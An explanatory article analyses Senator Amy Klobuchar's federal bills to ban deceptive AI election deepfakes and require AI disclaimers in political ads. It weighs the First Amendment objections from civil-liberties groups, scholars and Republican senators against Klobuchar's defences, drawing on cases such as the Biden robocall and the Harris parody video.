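# The First Amendment dispute over Amy Klobuchar's election deepfake bills

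## The two bills and the constitutional rules they must meet

Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, is the chief sponsor of two bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in federal election campaigns. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (the "ban bill") would prohibit certain deepfakes, which are audio, images or video in which AI makes a real person seem to say or do something they did not. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (the "disclaimer bill") would require political ads substantially generated by AI to carry a notice. Neither has become law. Civil liberties groups, several legal scholars and some Republican senators argue that such laws would restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Klobuchar maintains that her bills comply with it.

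Klobuchar will leave the Senate to become governor of Minnesota. She won the election on 3 November 2026 and takes office on 4 January 2027, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026).

### The ban bill

The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), is S. 1213. It would add a section to the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, the main federal statute on campaign finance. A clip must meet both parts of the bill's definition to count as deceptive AI-generated media.

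The first part concerns technology. An AI system that uses machine learning must have merged content with an image, audio or video, superimposed content onto one, or generated an inauthentic one, and the result must appear authentic. The bill doesn't cover a misleading cut that an editor makes by hand or an actor's impression of a candidate, even if it deceives people.

The second part concerns the clip's effect on a "reasonable person", the hypothetical ordinary observer whom judges use as a standard in many areas of law. This observer considers both the qualities of the clip and the channel that carries it, so the same fake voice might count as deceptive in a robocall but not on a comedian's page. The clip qualifies if it gives the observer a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the unaltered original would, as when AI removes the word "not" from a genuine speech.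 It also qualifies if the observer believes that it accurately shows a person's appearance, speech or conduct when that person did no such thing. This second test covers wholly synthetic media, which have no original for comparison.

The bill prohibits "materially deceptive" media. It defines "deceptive" media but not "materially", so a court would have to decide whether "materially" adds a requirement or merely repeats the definition.

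The prohibition applies to any "person, political committee, or other entity" that knowingly distributes such media, so it covers people who pass a fake along as well as those who make one. The bill does not require an intent to deceive, and it does not specify whether distributors must know that the clip is fake or only that they are distributing it.

The ban covers distribution in two situations. The first is distribution "in carrying out a Federal election activity", a term from existing law. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, lists four types of such activity, including voter registration drives and get-out-the-vote work, but the bill uses only the third. The regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, defines this type as a public communication that refers to a clearly identified federal candidate and promotes,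 supports, attacks or opposes any candidate for federal office. It need not urge anyone to vote a certain way. The eCFR's *Public communication* defines that term to include broadcasts, newspapers, mass mailings and telephone banks, but not internet posts unless someone pays to place or promote them. In practice, the first situation covers conventional political advertising. The fake in the ad need not depict a candidate, so an invented clip of a foreign leader praising one could qualify.

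The second route is much wider in one respect. It covers deceptive media "of a covered individual", meaning a federal candidate, that someone distributes to influence an election or solicit funds. It does not require payment or that the clip appear in an ad. The bill's wording therefore covers a private citizen who posts a fake video of a Senate candidate, hoping to sway a few friends. Coverage of the bill has tended to miss this. Axios (2025) described it as a ban on deceptive content about federal candidates "in political ads", and Klobuchar referred to "campaign ads" in her statement to the outlet.

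The bill has three exceptions:

- Broadcasters, cable operators and streaming services may show a prohibited fake in genuine news coverage if they clearly acknowledge that there are questions about its authenticity.
- Newspapers, magazines and online publications that routinely carry general news and commentary may publish one if they clearly state that it does not accurately represent the candidate's speech or conduct.
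- The ban does not apply to satire or parody. The bill defines neither term and asks for no label.

The news exceptions are the only ones that depend on labels, and they cover only news organisations. Other speakers get no exemption for labelling a fake, but a prominent label might well stop a reasonable person from believing the clip, which would put it outside the definition.

Enforcement rests mainly on lawsuits by candidates. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in the fake, or who is its subject, may ask a court for an injunction to stop its distribution, and courts must give that request priority over other business. The candidate may also sue for damages, and the court may award attorney's fees to the winning side. Other people depicted in a fake get no right to sue. The candidate must prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a heavier burden than the usual civil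 standard of more likely true than not, but a lighter one than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The bill lacks two limits that a reader might expect, a time window and a requirement of harm. The heading of its main section refers to distribution "prior to election", but the operative text sets no period, so the ban would apply even two years before a vote. Minnesota's statute covers the 90 days before an election, as Klobuchar told the Senate in the Congressional Record (2024). The candidate also need not show that the deepfake deceived an actual voter or hurt anyone's reputation, and the ban covers flattering deepfakes as well as vicious ones.

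The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024), numbered S. 2770, contains both the original text and the substitute that the Committee on Rules and Administration adopted in May 2024. The original went further than the current bill and would have made every violation "defamation per se", a legal term for statements so plainly damaging that a court presumes injury and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove it. The substitute removed that clause. It also replaced a loose reference to "artificial intelligence or machine learning" with the present wording about AI technology that uses machine learning or techniques of similar complexity.

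The committee also reordered the prohibition. In the original bill, the requirement of an intent to influence an election or solicit funds came after both routes and seemed to apply to both. The substitute replaces "intent" with "purpose" and places the phrase where it most naturally applies only to candidate media. This may make little difference, since an ad that promotes or attacks a candidate nearly always aims to influence an election. S. 1213 keeps the substitute's wording.

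### The disclaimer bill

Unlike the first bill, which imposes a ban, the second requires a label, and it covers far more material. The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) (S. 3875) applies to a "covered communication" in almost any medium, from billboards and mailings to telephone banks and the internet. The communication must expressly advocate for or against a candidate, refer to a candidate in the period from 120 days before a primary to the general election, or solicit contributions for a candidate, a political committee or someone who pays for such ads. Using a candidate's voice or likeness counts as referring to the candidate.

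The bill requires the notice when an ad contains an image, audio or video "created or materially altered" with generative AI, even if the content is not deceptive. A campaign must disclose its use of AI whether it generates a sunrise behind its slogan or fabricates an opponent's words. The bill has no exception for satire or parody.

It excludes AI edits only if they are minor, such as colour editing, cropping, resizing or cosmetic adjustments, and do not give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding than the unaltered version would. Cropping a crucial figure out of a photograph could therefore still require a notice.

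The statement must be "clear and conspicuous", and the bill describes forms that automatically meet this standard. For an image, the notice stays on the ad permanently, in letters at least as large as most of the ad's text or in a size that meets the existing rules for campaign disclaimers. For audio, a voice at the beginning or end takes at least four seconds to name the payer and say that it "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". A video with sound needs both, and the written notice must stay on screen throughout. The spoken wording suits some ads poorly, because a campaign that used AI for one picture in a thirty-second ad would have to attribute "the contents" of the whole ad to AI to be sure of complying.

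The FEC, not the candidate, would enforce this bill. It could impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each communication, depending on earlier violations and how widely the ad circulated. Failing to answer the agency's notice of a complaint in time would count as admitting the facts alleged in the complaint. The FEC would have 90 days to write detailed rules, but the duty would take effect immediately, whether or not the rules were ready.

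The committee also rewrote this bill in May 2024. The original required the notice on any covered communication with substantially AI-generated content. The substitute requires it only when a person spends money to finance the communication, which appears to exempt unpaid posts that the ban bill's second route would still cover.

### Progress in Congress

Klobuchar introduced the ban bill on 12 September 2023 with two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Susan Collins of Maine, and two fellow Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Michael Bennet of Colorado. She introduced the disclaimer bill on 6 March 2024, with the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski as cosponsor. By then she could cite a robocall from before New Hampshire's presidential primary that winter, in which a convincing imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to stay at home.

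The Rules Committee, which Klobuchar then chaired, approved each bill by 9 votes to 2 on 15 May 2024. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* described both votes as party-line, although the bills had Republican cosponsors. The committee also approved a third bill, on voluntary guidelines for election administrators, by 11 votes to 0.

On 31 July 2024 Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the two bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected to each, citing free speech. Both bills lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

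Klobuchar reintroduced the ban bill on 31 March 2025 with the same four cosponsors. It went back to the Rules Committee, and *Bill Texts*, a page from the legislative tracking service LegiScan, lists that referral as the bill's status. Representative Julie Johnson of Texas introduced a House companion in September 2025, and it was also still in committee in the spring of 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 5272*. The disclaimer bill seems to have returned only in the House, where Representative Joe Morelle of New York introduced it as the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* on 23 July 2026.

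All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the day before Klobuchar becomes governor, so any Senate revival will almost certainly need another lead sponsor. The subject is unlikely to go away. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) reported in May that House Democrats planned to push for rules on AI in political ads in 2027 if they won the chamber.

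### False speech and the First Amendment

If Congress passed the ban bill, a court would have to start from the fact that the First Amendment protects much false speech. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made it a crime to lie about military decorations, but the Supreme Court struck it down 6–3.

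The six justices gave different reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. He reasoned that the government could have answered lies like Alvarez's with a public database of medal winners, without restricting anyone's speech. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a less strict test but still found the statute too broad, partly because it did not require the lie to cause harm. Breyer wrote that a false statement is more likely to change behaviour in politics, for instance by winning a vote, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous there because the prosecution might change the election result.

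Some false speech is unprotected, including two kinds that matter for deepfakes, fraud and defamation. Fraud is, roughly, a knowingly false statement that leads someone to give up money or something else of value. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over criticism of official conduct must also prove with convincing clarity that the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to candidates.

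The ban bill overlaps with the exceptions for fraud and defamation but does not fit fully within either. A deepfake that asks for donations in a candidate's voice looks like ordinary fraud, but one that tries only to win votes does not. The bill's standard of proof is much like the one in *Sullivan*, but the bill does not require damage to reputation, as a defamation claim does.

If speech falls outside the exceptions, a court next asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speech conveys. The ban bill very probably is, because a judge would have to examine what a clip depicts, and whether the depiction is true, to decide whether the clip violated it. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it uses the means least restrictive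 of speech. Courts apply this test especially strictly to political speech, and few laws survive it.

In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The plurality applied strict scrutiny and accepted that a state has a compelling interest in protecting voters from confusion and undue influence. A defender of the ban bill could invoke the same interest, but would find it harder to show that the bill is narrowly tailored. The Stolen Valor Act of 2013, which Congress passed in response to *Alvarez*, is an example of narrower drafting. It punishes false claims about certain medals only when the liar means to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

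The disclaimer bill raises a different problem because it would force advertisers to include words they might prefer to leave out. Courts have applied a looser test to disclosure rules for campaign ads, requiring a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld such rules even as it struck down limits on corporate political spending. Klobuchar relies on those precedents, but her bill would require advertisers to disclose what tools they used to make an ad, in addition to who was behind it, which is what the rules in *Citizens United* covered.

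## The case that the bills restrict protected speech

On 14 May 2024, six civil liberties and free-market groups wrote to Klobuchar and Fischer to oppose the ban bill. TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, published the letter and signed it with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the California Policy Center. They were criticising the original text, which the Rules Committee replaced when it voted the next day, but the definition of deceptive media they objected to is almost unchanged in S. 1213.

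### Prior restraint

The groups argue that the bill is a prior restraint because it would prohibit speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so accepting that label would greatly strengthen the groups' case. But every law against a kind of speech, including defamation law, prohibits speech in advance in that sense. The doctrine targets orders that silence a speaker before a court has finally found the speech unlawful. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished court orders that forbid future speech from punishment after the fact.

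The bill's damages clause is therefore not a prior restraint, but its injunction clause may be. If a court held a full trial, found a clip unlawful and then banned only that clip, the order would be fairly easy to defend. But campaigns rarely leave time for a trial, so most candidates would want an order within days, based on a preliminary look at the evidence. Orders of that kind are the hardest to get under prior restraint doctrine.

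### Evidence that deepfakes sway voters

Strict scrutiny also requires the government to identify an actual problem and show that the restricted speech causes it. The groups wrote that generative AI seemed to have had no significant effect on the 2024 elections in the United States or abroad, and that people had quickly exposed nearly every notable political deepfake that year.

For research on persuasion, they relied mainly on a 2021 paper by Soubhik Barari and colleagues and a 2023 review from the University of North Carolina. They concluded that deepfakes are not significantly more credible, persuasive or emotionally manipulative than deceptive media made without AI, and that political ads and misinformation in general have fairly minor effects.

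Witnesses and senators had already argued over such findings at a Senate Rules Committee hearing in September 2023. Ari Cohn, TechFreedom's free speech counsel, cited a 2021 study that used a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren. He said it found that a deepfake was not really more likely to sway people than other manipulated media. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon countered with a 2020 study in which 85% of viewers found deepfakes credible. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, cited a RAND study of more than 2,500 people in which roughly a third to a half thought a deepfake was real.

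These figures are consistent. Merkley and Wiley were counting how many people a deepfake fools, while Cohn was comparing deepfakes with other fakes. A video that fools half its viewers can do no more damage than a doctored photograph that fools the same half. The raw count helps show that a problem exists, but the comparison matters more to whether Congress can justify a law that singles out AI.

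All of these studies predate the cheap and convincing tools available in the 2026 campaign, so they can't show how voters respond to current fakes. FIRE still considered the threat hypothetical in 2025. According to its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, no AI-generated media had decided or even materially affected an American election.

By November 2026, some critics of technology-specific bans took the danger more seriously. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cited a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people had used AI during California's June primary to manipulate footage of ballot counting and stir up claims of fraud. They also noted researchers' warnings that fabricated audio and video can be far more persuasive than a bare assertion. This is compatible with the 2021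 finding, because a bare assertion is less persuasive than a video doctored by hand.

The Los Angeles example also fits the ban bill poorly. Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of fraud. The ban bill would not cover most of that evidence, because it applies only to fakes that depict a federal candidate or appear in ads promoting or attacking one.

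Congress also cannot easily fill the gap with intuition. In *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014), Minnesota officials defending a law against false claims about ballot questions argued that common sense shows such claims change votes, and that secret ballots make the effect hard to measure. Judge Beam, writing for the federal appeals court that covers the state, replied that common sense alone cannot justify a restriction on political speech.

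### The Hines advertisement

The groups are most troubled that the bill would prohibit some messages that are true in substance. Its definition depends on what a clip depicts, so it can cover an ad whose overall message is true. The groups cite *Grimmett v. Freeman*, in which a federal appeals court ruled against a North Carolina election libel law partly because it allowed the state to punish true statements.

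The groups cite an ad about Bo Hines, a Republican who ran for a North Carolina seat in the U.S. House in 2022. It showed him mouthing the words "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues," which came from a 2017 article in the *Hartford Courant*, when Hines was playing college football at Yale. The groups say the ad was a deepfake made by his primary opponent and that it quoted him accurately.

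Anderson, in *Hines' challenge raises question*, reported for the television station WRAL that an outside group, Old North PAC, ran the ad and spent more than $600,000 to help Hines's main rival. Hines's campaign said a voice-over actor had read the quotation. Detection software labelled the video "suspicious", but Amanda Sturgill, a journalism professor, thought it was real footage of Hines that had been slowed down. If she and the campaign were right, the ad may have involved no AI, in which case the bill would not have applied to it.

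The example still works as a hypothetical. If AI had generated the clip, viewers would have wrongly believed that Hines spoke those words on camera. The bill's definition would probably cover such a clip. The PAC's best defence would be that an accurate quotation can't be "materially" deceptive, and the bill contains no guidance for judges on that question.

The ad also wasn't simply true. Hines had told the newspaper that he was a Republican but not a "social conservative". By 2022 he wanted the country to move further right, and a voter who watched the clip could easily have thought he was describing his current views. A printed quotation with its date would have been less likely to give that impression.

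The groups contrast the Hines ad with two misleading videos from 2020 that involved no AI. In one, Biden's campaign cut more than a dozen sentences from a speech by Donald Trump, so that he seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax. In the other, Representative Steve Scalise allegedly edited a conversation to make Biden appear to support defunding police departments. Cohn gave the Senate Rules Committee an older example, a 2012 ad in which Mitt Romney's campaign trimmed a speech by Barack Obama. Obama had been talking about infrastructure that supports businesses, but the cut made him seem to belittle business owners' work.

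The ban bill would not cover any of the three, though each arguably misled voters at least as badly as the Hines ad. Lawyers call such a law underinclusive, and judges often take the gap as a sign that the government isn't pursuing the interest it claims. The bill could also treat identical edits differently, since a campaign that used AI software to make the same splice might face a lawsuit.

### Earlier rulings on campaign speech

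To show that the bill is too broad, the groups draw on four court rulings, none of which involved deepfakes.

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The justices objected that it covered individuals with modest resources as well as organised campaigns, and leaflets handed out months before a vote. Both criticisms fit the ban bill, which covers private citizens and has no time window. But Ohio's law applied even to truthful leaflets, and, as Beam noted, the Court declined to rule on the state's separate laws against false campaign statements.

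In *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015), the highest court in Massachusetts struck down a law against false statements about candidates, objecting that it reached even "two friends engaged in a spirited political discussion in a local pub." The groups say that the ban bill likewise treats messages between family and friends the same as mass-distributed campaign material.

This objection overstates the bill's reach. Because of the bill's purpose requirement, someone who sends their brother a fake clip of a senator just as a curiosity doesn't violate it. But people often discuss politics with friends to persuade them, so the objection is still partly right.

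The Minnesota law at issue in *281 Care* punished only people who knew their claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, and officials argued that this protected honest speakers. Beam disagreed, because anyone could file a complaint and the accused then had to spend time and money answering it, often at the height of a campaign. He cited figures from Ohio, which had a similar law. Between 2001 and 2010, Ohio's elections commission found 90 violations and dismissed 420 other complaints, 260 of them for lack of probable cause.

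Ohio's law later fell too. In 2010 the advocacy group Susan B. Anthony List accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the commission, and the group sued. Chief Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, accepted that Ohio had a compelling interest in fair elections but found five faults in the law:

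- The process might not finish before the election.
- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before a hearing.
- The law covered immaterial lies, even one about a candidate's shoe size.
- It applied to commercial intermediaries as well as to the speakers themselves.
- It covered both too much speech and too little.

Klobuchar's bill avoids some of these problems. It creates no commission like Ohio's, it at least contains the word "materially", and it lets only the affected candidate sue. Limiting lawsuits to candidates helps less than it seems to, because candidates have the most to gain from a well-timed lawsuit, and both judges worried about complaints from political opponents. The bill would also become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, which allows anyone to file a complaint with the FEC about a violation, and nothing in the bill clearly rules out such complaints. Because the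 bill's media exceptions protect news coverage but not paid ads, a station that knowingly carried a deceptive ad could be liable.

These precedents are strong but not conclusive, because the two federal appeals rulings bind only the courts in their own regions and *Lucas* rests on the Massachusetts constitution. Beam acknowledged that the Supreme Court had yet to decide how far a state may regulate false statements during campaigns.

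### Counterspeech

The groups' less restrictive alternative is counterspeech, which means answering fakes with the truth. They argue that it is already working because journalists and campaigns debunk deepfakes quickly. Cohn also suggested education, telling the Senate Rules Committee that viewers with more digital literacy and political knowledge were better at judging deepfakes in the 2021 study. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, likewise favours private remedies such as crowd-sourced fact-checking.

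In his classic defence of counterspeech in *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that more speech is the remedy "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. A fake that appears the night before a vote may leave no time for that. Minnesota's officials raised this problem in *281 Care*. Beam answered that if counterspeech couldn't fix it, neither could the statute, because its slow and easily abused procedure might do more damage at the end of a campaign.

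His answer applies less well to the ban bill, because a court could issue an injunction within days. But a faster order looks more like a prior restraint. The groups have a stronger argument about earlier fakes, because the bill would ban a clip that appears a year before the election, when the candidate has plenty of time to reply. Limiting the ban to the last few weeks before the election would address much of this objection.

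### Vague terms and the Republican objections

Critics of the ban bill can plausibly argue that it is vague because it doesn't define "materially". If the word adds nothing to "deceptive", the ban could cover a fake about something no voter cares about. If it adds a requirement, speakers have to guess what that requirement is.

At the Senate Rules Committee hearing, Fischer asked about the bill's other flexible standard, the "reasonable person". Cohn replied that an educated viewer might see through an edit that misleads someone else, and that voters differ about which facts matter. Judges apply reasonable-person tests in many areas of law, so this objection is weak on its own. It is stronger against a law that also leaves "materially" undefined, because cautious speakers will avoid even lawful speech when they can't tell what is prohibited.

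Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee asked whether Biden's campaign might break such a law by using AI photo software to make him look younger. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, said that it potentially could, and asked why the law should treat software differently from makeup and lighting. The example has some basis in the bill, which refers to a fundamentally different impression of someone's "appearance", but light retouching is unlikely to qualify. Since Biden would not sue his own campaign, the likelier risk would be a rival's complaint to the FEC.

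Chilson also warned that campaign lawyers would advise caution if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit for defamation "per se". The committee later removed the defamation clause, which eases that concern, but candidates could still sue for damages and attorney's fees.

When Fischer blocked the ban bill in July 2024, she told the Senate that its vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech, according to the Congressional Record. She also said that it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic elections bill that never became law, and that it would prohibit ads made with common editing programs. This last claim overstates the bill's reach, because an ad made with such a program violates the bill only if the result looks authentic and misleads a reasonable person.

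Mitch McConnell (2024), then the Senate's Republican leader, said in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* that the core question was whether politicians should get another tool to take down speech they dislike. He pointed out that candidates can already challenge ads and ask broadcasters to remove them, as Hines did. He also objected that banning unpaid speech would go further than anything in 50 years of modern campaign finance law. The bill's text supports that concern, because a private citizen's unpaid post can violate the ban.

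Republicans are divided on this. Hawley and Collins cosponsor the ban bill, and the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023) quoted him as wanting to protect voters from manipulation "by artificial intelligence companies". The bill only partly serves that aim, since it penalises whoever distributes a fake and places no duty on a company merely for building the tool.

### Scholars and the case for narrower laws

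The legal scholars who have commented on state deepfake laws are mostly sceptical, though to varying degrees. After the first ruling against such a law, Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment specialist, told The Washington Times (2024) that he wasn't sure other courts would share the judge's hostility to restrictions on deliberate campaign lies. He said *Alvarez* established that false statements have some protection, but protecting them as fully as true ones would be a further step. "Maybe some courts will say it's different when it's a deepfake," he said. They might do so because the earlier cases mostly involved claims that voters could discount as partisan, whereas a deepfake passes for a recording.

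In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Clay Calvert puts more weight on satire. He relies on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and urges lawmakers to leave room for satirists and prefer counterspeech. The 2024 coalition letter never mentions satire, although every version of the ban bill has exempted it without requiring a label. This omission matters because the bill thereby exempts some of the speech that opponents most want to protect. Even with the exemption, a satirist might have to persuade a judge that a realistic fake was a joke.

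FIRE's main concern in 2025 was that candidates would abuse deepfake laws. It argued that no technology can reliably detect whether AI produced a clip, so a candidate could challenge any unflattering material, including genuine footage. The ban bill requires clear and convincing evidence, which would make such a suit hard to win, but the person who posted the clip would still have to pay for a defence.

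FIRE also argues that existing fraud and defamation laws are enough. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire gives some reason to doubt this. Prosecutors charged the consultant behind the call with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate under state law, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, according to Gardner and Cleland. His lawyers argued that the national party hadn't sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission did impose a $6 million fine under its caller ID rules.

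Several critics would accept a law against lies about the voting process. Jeff Kosseff of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, thinks more speech is the best remedy for election deepfakes in general. But he told Belanger, a reporter for Ars Technica, that the government might be able to regulate deepfakes about the mechanics of voting. Cohn told the senators that the government's interest is strongest in regulating such lies. Gardner and Cleland would also cover the impersonation of candidates and election officials, whatever the technology, but only shortly before a vote and only when the speaker knowingly tries to deceive. The ban bill has no rule against lies about the voting process. If someone cloned a county clerk's voice to announce the wrong election date, the bill would apply only if the message also promoted or attacked a federal candidate.

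## Klobuchar's replies on tailoring, parody and disclaimers

Klobuchar made her fullest defence of the two bills on 31 July 2024, when she asked the Senate to pass them. According to the Congressional Record, she said they "can mesh together". The ban would cover the most deceptive fakes, which she called "the worst of the worst", and the disclaimer bill would require a notice on other ads that rely heavily on AI. Her speech contained little legal argument, but she and her allies had offered more at the Rules Committee's hearing in September 2023.

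### A ban on "the worst of the worst"

Klobuchar told the Senate that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the ban so that courts could uphold it, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. She said Hawley would never back a "radical or broad" bill. She also listed endorsements from more than 40 national security experts and current and former officials, including the former defence secretaries Chuck Hagel and Leon Panetta, and from companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. The endorsements show that worry about deepfakes crosses party lines, but they are weak evidence of narrow tailoring, which depends on the bill's text.

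Klobuchar's better argument is that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. At the Senate Rules Committee's 2023 hearing, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, she left most of the detail to Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the FEC. Potter said there was "no countervailing First Amendment right to intentionally defraud voters in elections". He argued that a candidate who misdescribes an opponent's position is still expressing an opinion, even a false one, whereas someone who fabricates the opponent's voice is expressing no opinion of their own and is falsifying who is speaking.

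Potter put the selectively edited clips of Obama and Trump on the protected side of that line, because both men had said the words. This distinction partly answers the complaint that the ban is underinclusive, since it gives Congress a reason to treat invented speech differently from misleading edits of real speech. It doesn't explain why the ban should cover a cloned voice but not a skilled impressionist. It is also hard to apply to the Hines ad, because Hines really had said the words to a newspaper.

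Cohn objected that fraud normally requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer damage, and that Congress can't presume both. But when Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia described a realistic ad that faked a statement by Fischer to mislead voters, Cohn said he thought he agreed with Ossoff in principle but didn't know how to write a law that would satisfy strict scrutiny.

The ban bill is broader than the case its supporters made for it. Potter and Ossoff described intentional deception, and Klobuchar told the Senate that platforms must take down fakes that are "deliberately and intentionally misleading voters", but the bill requires no intent to deceive. She also said it would let "the defamed candidate" sue, although it requires no harm to reputation. Adding both requirements would bring the bill much closer to the fraud and defamation laws she invokes.

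One of her own examples also seems milder than "the worst of the worst". In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad that imagined the country after Biden's re-election, with realistic AI pictures of boarded-up shops, military patrols and crowds of immigrants. *Amy Klobuchar just put Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on notice* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Klobuchar said the proposed rules would probably ban such an ad. The bill's text suggests that they would not, because a reasonable person would take pictures of the future as a prediction and not as a record of what anyone had done. If she was right, the ban would cover a party's opinion about where its opponent's policies would lead. The bill applies much more clearly to her other example from the interview, a fake image used by Ron DeSantis's campaign that showed Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease expert,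 in an embrace that never happened.

Klobuchar answered the charge of vagueness after Hagerty raised the example of a younger-looking Biden, saying that the bill targets "materially deceptive" ads, not cosmetic changes. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, added that courts are well equipped to apply a materiality test. Judges apply such tests in fraud cases, where a fact is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The bill doesn't include that definition, though it could do so in one sentence.

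Potter also suggested a narrower remedy. Existing law bars candidates and their campaigns from fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate on a matter that damages that candidate, and he wanted Congress to extend this rule to everyone. In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced a bill that would do so (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill*, 2026). Their AI Ads Act would also state that the rule covers AI content and drop the damage requirement.

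### The New Hampshire robocall

Klobuchar's main example is the robocall that imitated Biden's voice in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary. She told the Senate that people believed Biden was asking them not to vote. The call closely fits Potter's theory because it expressed no opinion the caller was willing to acknowledge and relied entirely on the imitation of Biden's voice to persuade people.

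The ban bill would probably have covered the fake Biden call, because it imitated a federal candidate and its maker sent it out to affect an election. At the consultant's state trial, the defence argued that Biden was not a declared candidate. The bill would have avoided that argument, since federal campaign law generally makes a person a candidate after raising or spending more than $5,000, and Biden had passed that mark long before.

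The bill's remedies would have helped less. An injunction can't undo thousands of phone calls already answered, so Biden could only have sued for damages. The threat of damages might deter a campaign consultant, but it would do little to deter an anonymous or foreign caller.

The case also justifies a much narrower law than the one Klobuchar proposed. The robocall discouraged people from voting and arrived just before the primary. Even Cohn thinks the government's interest is strongest when lies concern the voting process. A ban on impersonating candidates to keep people from the polls, limited to the weeks before an election, would cover the robocall but not a fake about tax policy released a year earlier.

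### The example of the states

Klobuchar also pointed out that 18 states, including Republican strongholds such as Mississippi and Idaho, had passed laws on AI in elections. Utah's legislature had passed its disclaimer law unanimously. She challenged her colleagues to say that DeSantis, as governor of Florida, had signed an unconstitutional law.

These votes undercut the suggestion that only Democrats want such rules, but they don't settle whether the rules are valid. The Senate passed the original Stolen Valor Act by unanimous consent, and the Supreme Court still struck it down. Klobuchar also acknowledged that the state laws were "mostly disclaimers", so they support her second bill more than the ban. When she spoke, no court had struck down any of these new laws. Federal judges have since ruled against several. One was a disclosure law from a Republican state, as Ambarian (2026) reported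 in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*.

Klobuchar's warning that the country couldn't rely on a "patchwork" of state laws and voluntary promises from technology companies has held up better. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blamed such a patchwork for the many AI ads in the 2026 campaign that carried no disclosure. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that state laws had not stopped campaigns from leaving out disclosures. A federal rule would give federal races one standard. But missing labels don't show that voters were deceived, and some of these ads were obviously fake.

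### Parody and the Harris video

Five days before Klobuchar's speech, Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who calls himself Mr Reagan, posted a reworked version of Kamala Harris's first presidential campaign ad. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice mentioned Biden's "senility" and called her a "diversity hire". Kohls captioned the post as a parody, but the video itself had no such label, according to Public Citizen's *Letter to Elon Musk and X*.

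Elon Musk, who owns the social media platform X, then shared the video with the comment "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, but without the word "parody". *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) reported that his post had more than 123 million views within three days. The Minnesota Star Tribune wrote in an editorial that Musk didn't add that the video was a parody until days later.

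Klobuchar told the Senate that the video was a parody and so fell outside the ban, but that it should carry a disclaimer because some people would hear only a few sentences and think Harris had said them. This example most clearly shows her two-tier design, in which the ban exempts satire and a label protects viewers who don't recognize it as satire.

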